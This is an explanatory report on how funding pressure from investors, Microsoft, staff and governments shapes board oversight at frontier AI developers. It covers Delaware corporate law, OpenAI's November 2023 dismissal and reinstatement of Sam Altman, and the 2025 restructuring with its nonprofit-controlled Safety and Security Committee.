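# Board oversight and strategic focus in frontier AI developers under commercial and government funding pressure

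## How AI developers are funded and governed

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some began with a public mission in their founding documents. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a charter that commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Training these models takes far more money than a young technology company normally raises. The legal scholar Gad Weiss reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, when the median company at that stage raised $11 million, and $580 million in its second, when the median was $23 million.

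Frontier AI developers get money from investors, cloud companies, customers and governments, all of which expect something in return. How much these expectations constrain a developer depends on the legal powers of the people who run it and on what else they could do if a funder objected.

### Boards, duties and legal forms

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. Most American startups, including OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic, incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the direction of its board, except where the certificate of incorporation (the charter) provides otherwise, so founders can use the charter to give some of the board's powers to others. *The Delaware Way*, the state's short guide to its company law, says the board usually sets long-term strategy, hires and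 fires the executives, approves major transactions and makes a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law. A lab's directors can therefore dismiss the chief executive, decline a huge computing contract or hold back a model. They work part-time and rely mostly on information from the executives.

Directors' powers come with fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves, and care means informing themselves before they decide. Delaware courts are lenient about care. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Courts are stricter about loyalty. If most of the board had a conflicting interest in a deal, the directors generally have to show that it was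 entirely fair to the company. A company's charter can protect directors from having to pay damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only where doing so helps the shareholders financially, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley on a recent judgment. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is also a for-profit company with shareholders, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

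The balancing duty binds directors only loosely. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the mission's intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less). Directors who are informed and disinterested satisfy the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders unless the charter goes further. Cooley notes that since 2020 a public benefit corporation has not needed a supermajority vote to become an ordinary company.

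The public benefit corporation (PBC) form permits a board to turn down a profitable deal for the sake of the mission but does not require it to. Weiss thinks this permission adds little, because directors of an ordinary company can usually defend safety spending as good for long-run value, and courts rarely interfere.

The first Delaware ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) came in July 2026 and concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The company needed $17 million in minimum cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debt, and had failed to sell new shares, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs*. Two existing investors supplied convertible debt that would take their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated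 the financing, and the court dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The plaintiffs complained mainly that the directors had not tested the market properly for better terms, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat a shareholder's claim that a PBC had given up its purpose for money. The lenient test the court applied would presumably also have protected the directors if they had refused the financing, but the company would still have lacked the cash its debt terms required.

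A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court to enforce that duty. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have no such public overseer. But attorneys general may not provide much oversight. Weiss cites other legal scholars who describe them as short of resources and slow to act. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, which is a large part of why OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019.

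For-profit companies can also separate control rights (powers to elect directors, vote or veto) from economic rights (claims on the company's profits and value). In a normal startup, investors get both. They buy preferred shares, which carry privileges over common stock, and take board seats, which let them influence the choice of senior managers, the budget and any sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A charter can instead create one class of shares that elects directors but has almost no claim on profits, and sell investors another class that has a claim on profits but almost no power to elect directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a version of this split. A mission body (a foundation at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic) can choose all or most of the directors, while investors and staff hold most of the economic value. Some such arrangements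 include an investor override, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the mission body or cancel its powers.

### Where the money comes from

| Source | What it supplies | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors, such as venture capital funds | Cash for shares, usually in stages | The next round, and the vote of confidence that other investors look for |
| Strategic investors, such as cloud companies | Cash, computing power and a sales channel | Any of these, or all of them together |
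| Suppliers under compute commitments | Data-centre capacity for years ahead | Further capacity, or leniency when a payment is due |
| Customers | Revenue | Renewal |
| Governments as buyers | Revenue, and standing with other buyers | The contract, and eligibility for the next one |
| Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth | Very large sums from a single holder | Follow-on money, and sometimes goodwill in the home market |
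| Public shareholders | Cash when the company lists or sells new shares | Their votes, and their appetite for more shares |

Compute commitments are expenses, but the table includes them because the supplier pays for the data centre up front and the lab pays the supplier over many years, often whether or not it uses the capacity. The rows also overlap. A cloud company may be a lab's shareholder, supplier and reseller at once, and a government may regulate a lab whose products its own departments rely on. PBCs can also list on a stock exchange, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade publicly or plan to.

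Resource dependence theory, set out by Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) in *The External Control of Organizations*, holds that whoever supplies what an organisation cannot do without gains influence over what it does. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces the theory's account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. A lab may therefore value a cloud supplier highly and still be fairly free if three others would take its business. Power can also run in both directions, since a supplier that has built data centres for one lab depends on that lab's survival.

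The theory also holds that funders want different things, so satisfying one limits what an organisation can later do for another. It adds that power inside an organisation goes to the people who cope best with outside demands. In a lab, those people are likely to be the executives who can bring in capital and chips, which a director whose job is to guard the mission cannot do.

Critics of resource dependence theory include Pfeffer, who complained in 2003 that it had become little more than a metaphor. Wry and colleagues reviewed every article in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011 that cited the book that set out the theory. They found that the great majority mentioned it only in passing, but that its predictions about mergers, alliances, shared directors and changes of chief executive had largely held up. This is decent evidence that organisations rearrange themselves around their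 dependencies, but it doesn't measure how much a particular funder can extract from a particular lab.

Mission drift is a gradual shift of effort and decisions away from an organisation's stated purpose and towards whatever brings in money. It can happen without anyone making a threat. A lab might move ten researchers from safety work to a product customers want, then ten more, with a sensible reason each time. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) attribute the problem to having to account for two kinds of performance to several groups. Drift is also hard to prove, because a lab's leaders may sincerely believe that the mission now requires more revenue.

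### Leverage over a safety-minded board

Weiss concludes that when a startup gives formal control to outsiders who have no financial stake and whose job is to protect the public, other people's informal leverage can outweigh that control.

Investors gain influence over a startup by funding it in stages. A startup that has nearly spent its last round has little bargaining power. It can look for new investors, but they will wonder why the existing ones stopped funding it. An investor can therefore demand an earlier product release as a condition of the next round.

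Strategic partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing backer, offer computing power and data as well as cash. They can push a lab towards their own aims, such as early access to its technology or more cloud computing sales. Limits on investors' profits do little to restrain these partners, because much of their gain comes from that access and those sales.

Founders can gain leverage over a company by threatening to leave. If a chief executive's reputation attracts the staff and the money, a threat to resign over a safety policy can endanger the company as much as a funder's refusal to pay. Weiss cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later.

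None of this requires weak or corrupt directors, and Weiss has a small model to show why. Let V be the net value to society of a product as it stands. A safety feature would add 10 to that value and make the product somewhat less profitable. An investor threatens to cut off all funds unless the lab releases the product now, and closing the lab is worth 0. The directors care only about society. Left alone, they choose the better of V + 10 and 0. Under the threat, they choose the better of V and 0. The damage done by the threat is therefore

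max(V + 10, 0) − max(V, 0).

If V, the product's value to society without the feature, is −15, the threat does no harm, because the directors would never have released the product. If V is −5, society loses 5, because the feature would have made the product worth releasing and now the lab closes instead. If V is 5, the directors release the product without the feature, since a fairly good product is better than none, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. The threat therefore does the most harm when the product is already good enough to release, and the directors then give in for public-spirited reasons. Only directors determined to avoid risk no matter what would hold out, and Weiss thinks they would also do harm, by blocking useful products.

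The result depends heavily on valuing closure at zero. Suppose the directors believe that a less careful rival would take the lab's place, and therefore value closing at −8. Faced with the same threat of closure, they will now release a product worth −5, even though it does net harm, and consider that the responsible choice. This reasoning can justify many concessions, and nobody outside the lab can easily check the −8 estimate.

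The threat also works only if nobody else would provide the money. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's account of recent AI financings, describes founders in such demand that investors accept weaker vetoes. For example, investors may be able to block a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. Here Emerson's rule works in the lab's favour. This helps a safety aim only where the founders share it, because the power investors give up goes to the founders and not to a mission body.

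### What a refusal costs

A hypothetical lab has revenue of $20 billion a year, fixed computing bills of $15 billion and other costs of $4 billion, which leaves a surplus of $1 billion. A customer who pays $2 billion a year asks for a use that the directors consider unsafe. If they refuse and lose the contract, revenue drops to $18 billion while costs stay at $19 billion, leaving a deficit of $1 billion. The directors must then raise new capital from investors, who can set conditions that might include winning the customer back.

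A second lab with fixed computing bills of $8 billion, but otherwise the same finances, would have a surplus of $8 billion, or $6 billion after losing the contract. Its directors could refuse and lose the contract without raising outside money. The first lab can lose 5% of its revenue before it needs outside money, and the second can lose 40%, even if their charters and boards are identical.

An actual lab could reduce the loss by selling its spare capacity, but a lab that already spends more than it earns has no profit to absorb a loss. Either way, directors who sign a long compute commitment are also deciding how much their successors will be able to refuse.

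*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether anyone can refuse. It defines control as requiring a person who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system, and reverse what it has done, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this from technical control, which is whether a system can in fact be monitored and shut down. A person may lack any one of the abilities they list. Weiss, for instance, doubts that outside directors can spot a technical danger as well as the founders can, which would mean they fail at detection. Rosenbacke and colleagues also treat a power to stop a system as only a claim if nobody has ever used or tested it. That is a severe standard for a board that has never had cause to stop anything, though they accept an honest admission that this is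 the case. They offer a proposal, not a study of results, and three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Their definition is still stricter and more useful than asking who has the votes.

Some argue that funders could use their leverage for safety by refusing to hold shares in or buy from any lab that cannot name the person able to halt a release. Dependence on outside money can push a lab toward or away from safety, depending on what each funder wants.

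An assessment of any developer needs to establish who could have refused a deal or a release, on paper and in practice, and whether they ever did. It should also identify who supplied the money, what else that funder wanted, and what the developer turned down. Declined deals are the hardest to identify, because companies announce the deals they sign and seldom mention the ones they decline. A lab with no recorded refusals may have taken every deal on offer, or it may have declined some without saying so.

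## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They clearly had the legal right to do so, but within five days they agreed to take him back, and most of those who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but by then most of the people involved had testified under oath.

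### The board's legal position

The board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of the organisation, governed every company beneath it. The directors owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

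The investors' money went into the for-profit arm, which also gave equity to staff. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* reproduces part of its operating agreement, which put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned that the company might never make one. Investors also accepted a profit cap of up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, calculates that this cap would be $1.3 trillion on Microsoft's $13 billion, so it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. Microsoft's actual terms were tighter. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment,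 growing by 20% a year from 2025. That still gave Microsoft a strong interest in OpenAI's commercial success.

Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of work by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, who think the board did too much. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders with no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could remove the chief executive without investors' approval.

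### What OpenAI needed from Microsoft and its staff

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $12 billion afterwards, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Much of this is believed to have been credit for Microsoft's own cloud, so Microsoft supplied both OpenAI's capital and its computing power. *Amoral Drift* quotes Altman telling an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. At the trial, a Microsoft witness, Wetter, accepted that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the for-profit's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions. GeekWire also reports his testimony that Microsoft had never refused a request.

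Microsoft supplied OpenAI but also depended on it. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and so had taken on a "massive dependency" on the lab. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke, and the company had good reason to intervene quickly.

OpenAI also depended on its researchers, whom competitors were eager to hire and whom it paid partly in equity. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. Investors then began pulling out of the sale and considered marking the company's equity down to zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up about 176% from $29 billion a year earlier. (*Amoral Drift* incorrectly gives the rise as nearly 300%.)

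### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned. In an announcement that day, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). Nadella, who had no warning, testified that a director should have called him beforehand because Microsoft was the largest investor (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

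By Saturday Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. On Sunday he publicly restated Microsoft's commitment to its partnership with OpenAI. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed it, to keep the company from being destroyed, according to his testimony in Fortune (2026).

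The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger, as Sutskever confirmed at the trial, Republic World reported, but no merger followed. On 21 November they agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella welcomed the changes as a "first essential step" towards better governance.

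### How the pressure worked

Employees with shares to sell had a financial reason to want the crisis over. But their threat to leave would have been weak on its own, because a mass departure would have wiped out the shares' value. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone would have offset much of that loss. Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). That was as much as investors had valued OpenAI at a year earlier.

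Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She also said that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Weiss's model of public-spirited directors who give in helps explain what she meant. By their own standards, OpenAI's directors faced something arguably worse than closure. The same researchers would build similar models inside Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and whose directors owed the mission nothing. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer a nonprofit with Altman in charge to one with hardly any staff.

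Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that employees were already planning to leave and that he wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. His account may well be true, and it does not contradict Toner's, because a job offer meant to keep employees away from competitors still gave them somewhere to go.

Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the departing directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella, two of his executives and Altman discussed candidates by text message, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, joined in March 2024. Nadella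 said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

### The independent review and the sworn testimony

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors or customers. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without first telling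 key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

Former directors and executives largely agreed at the trial that trust had collapsed. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Toner described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said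 he was not aware of them.

The testimony conflicts with the review on safety. Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. McCauley testified that directors increasingly doubted that they could oversee the for-profit company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Trust and safety are hard to separate in these accounts, since one of the alleged lies was about a safety check.

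Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a safety concern. WilmerHale's conclusion that no director voted because a particular product was dangerous is compatible with McCauley's claim that directors feared being unable to find out if one was. The published summary is too short to show how the firm handled claims like Murati's. The witnesses had an interest in making their past decisions look good, as did the new board, which had just endorsed Altman's return.

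A smaller conflict concerns how carefully the old board proceeded. Its announcement described a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale found that the board had shortened its timetable and held no full inquiry, but also concluded that the announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. One director, Sutskever, had collected evidence for a year, so both descriptions could be accurate if the board as a whole decided in a hurry.

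### Did money defeat the board?

*Amoral Drift* borrows its central term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their 2017 account, public companies abandon social commitments because a bidder can offer shareholders a higher price and then run the business without those commitments. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that one vote will hardly affect the outcome. Boards that want to avoid a takeover therefore drop the commitments themselves. OpenAI had prevented such takeovers by denying investors any vote. *Amoral Drift* argues that the danger then came from "superstakeholders", people or companies that supply something the lab cannot do without and also hold a claim on its profits. It counts both OpenAI's employees and Microsoft as superstakeholders.

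The events fit much of this account. The people who reversed the decision could take labour and computing power elsewhere, and no shareholder vote was involved. The evidence on motive is thinner. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite holding equity, which was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Murati criticised Altman severely but wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The signatures on the staff's letter do not show whether people were protecting their shares, their colleagues or their work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) likened the staff's action to "informal unionization", which workers without equity can also do. *Amoral Drift* describes its own account of the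 crisis as speculative.

In a December 2023 article in the Harvard Business Review, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita placed more weight on capital. According to Matteo Gatti's review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Tallarita first argues that if a company's governance restricts it but its employees can leave, another company can hire them and escape the restrictions. Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI this way without paying its shareholders. Even if lawyers could write a perfect contract that stopped a lab from pursuing profit, he argues, the lab would struggle to raise money against competitors that left the matter vague, because most investors want a return. Tallarita concluded that companies should keep experimenting with governance, but that governments would have to deal with catastrophic risk.

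His point about talent fits the five days closely. There is less evidence from those days for his point about capital, because the reported testimony does not describe Microsoft threatening to withhold cash or computing power. OpenAI's later history supports that point better. The company argued that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI, and in 2025 it removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Witnesses disagreed about how much money the mission required. Sutskever said that without funding "there is no big computer". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said that commercial products needed Microsoft's computing power but the mission did not necessarily.

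A competing interpretation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They publicly explained the removal of a popular chief executive in one sentence about candour. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear reasons from them. Murati, whom they had just put in charge, also pressed them for a fuller account. If they had shared Sutskever's evidence, lined up a lasting successor and spoken to Microsoft first, some of the staff might have accepted the decision. Sutskever and Murati had serious complaints about Altman and were natural allies, yet the board lost the support of both. But warning Microsoft would have risked alerting Altman, whom the directors did not trust, and would have given Microsoft and Altman more time to organise.

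The board's poor preparation probably explains why so many people turned on it at once, but it does less to explain why the directors had no time to recover. In most organisations, an unpopular dismissal brings weeks of complaints and some resignations, because the staff cannot all move to one new employer over a weekend. Microsoft's money made such a move possible at OpenAI. Microsoft's role in the reversal is therefore much clearer than any role it may have had in the dismissal, which no funder is known to have sought.

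The new board's reforms in March 2024 were mainly procedural. It adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, created a whistleblower hotline and new committees, and restored Altman's seat. None of these measures reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft or changed how the company paid its staff.

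## Nonprofit control of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

Altman's return left OpenAI's nonprofit in charge of a company whose investors could earn only capped profits, and within a year new investors wanted the cap gone. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit without caps, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Because this condition was in the contract, the investors did not need to threaten to withhold a later round, the tactic Weiss describes.

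In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. It said this would let it raise "the necessary capital with conventional terms", as quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

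### What the attorneys general required

Two state officials could challenge the plan in court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". It had already conceded the main point on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits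 this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

In late October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 commitments. This table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the PBC's directors and oversees safety decisions |
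| Mission ahead of profit | On every decision | On none | On safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the value soars |
| Control of AGI once it exists | Nonprofit | No special right | Only the powers in the first two rows |

Investors accepted the nonprofit's control once they had the uncapped profits they had asked for. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The attorneys general's involvement did not deter these investors, so mission control may be easier for a lab to keep than OpenAI's first plan implied. But investors may also have accepted it because they never expected anyone to use it.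 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, though it lasted only five days.

### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's office, 2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation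 must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a cut in the Class N rights.

The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, so the power meant to restrain the company lasts only as long as the directors want to keep it. They would still owe their duty to the mission, and surrendering the shares would presumably count as a change of control and trigger the notice.

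Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors cannot fully override the Foundation, because it still fills the empty seats, but they can punish a director whom they consider too cautious.

### The 26% stake

The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company in October 2025. It could sell this whole stake and still choose the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

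The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report on its tax filing. Its percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation now owns about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion, if the March 2026 funding round consisted entirely of new shares.

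The Foundation's stake helps protect directors from removal by shareholders. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its original 26%, holders of the other 74% would need about nine-tenths of their own votes to reach the required two-thirds of the total. They could not succeed without Microsoft, which had about 27% after the restructuring.

But the Foundation's stake in OpenAI also gives it a financial reason to avoid delays. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, a $190 billion holding would lose $9.5 billion, more than nine times what the Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant over the following year. The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed.

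### Safety decisions on the mission alone

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the mission against shareholders' interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission. In the words of the memorandum, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This goes well beyond Delaware's default law and should protect a board that stops a profitable release. A shareholder who sued over the lost profit would have to argue that the decision was not really about safety.

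Neither attorney general's published terms fully define "safety and security", and Bracy and Aguilar complain that the company's charter does not define it either. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not expressly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Long computing contracts, prices and the choice of customers presumably fall under the ordinary balance as well, though they largely determine how much a halt would cost. A board could weigh shareholders' interests in the usual way when signing a huge compute contract, then have to ignore those interests when deciding whether to hold back the model that was going to pay for it.

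The rule also prohibits a motive but not any particular decision. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A director who believes this, or who believes that revenue pays for safety research, can approve a risky release for the sake of the mission alone. Weiss's public-spirited directors give in to investors by this kind of reasoning, which a rule about motives does not prevent.

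OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, according to an article in The Conversation. For the purposes of the agreement, however, the memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one on the tax form. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". Dropping the word is a poor sign of the company's priorities, but it did not change what the directors promised.

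### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) applies this rule on the Foundation's behalf. Both attorneys general insisted that it remain a committee of the Foundation rather than the PBC, and that its chair have no seat on the PBC's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the PBC's board and committee meetings. The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

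The memorandum also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, through a contract between the PBC and the Foundation. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the approval right is. The committee oversees both the development and release of models, but the strongest measure the memorandum specifies is halting a release. It is less clear that the committee could stop a training run or an internal test.

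Its right to information also has a gap. Kolter receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information the company shares with them. Managers have no evident duty to tell Kolter about a problem they have not reported to the PBC's board.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Musk's defeat at the trial left the agreements with the attorneys general in place.

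Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether anyone has used a power to stop a system, and Kolter's testimony that the committee requested delays without meeting resistance is some evidence that it has. Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging but says it is still unclear when or why the committee asked for the delays. The lack of resistance may show that executives respect the committee, or it may mean that the delays were short and had little commercial cost. Nobody has yet reported the committee holding back a model against the wishes of executives, a large customer or an investor, which would be a much harder test of its authority.

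### Who sits on the boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board and so supervised themselves. If the Foundation wanted to remove PBC directors for neglecting safety, PBC directors would hold most of the votes.

Directors who sit on both boards have the advantage of hearing about the business first-hand, whereas a wholly separate nonprofit board might know very little about it. But they must also remember which duty applies in which meeting. The memorandum addresses this with annual training, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer delivers with outside lawyers. That seems a weak remedy for a conflict built into the structure.

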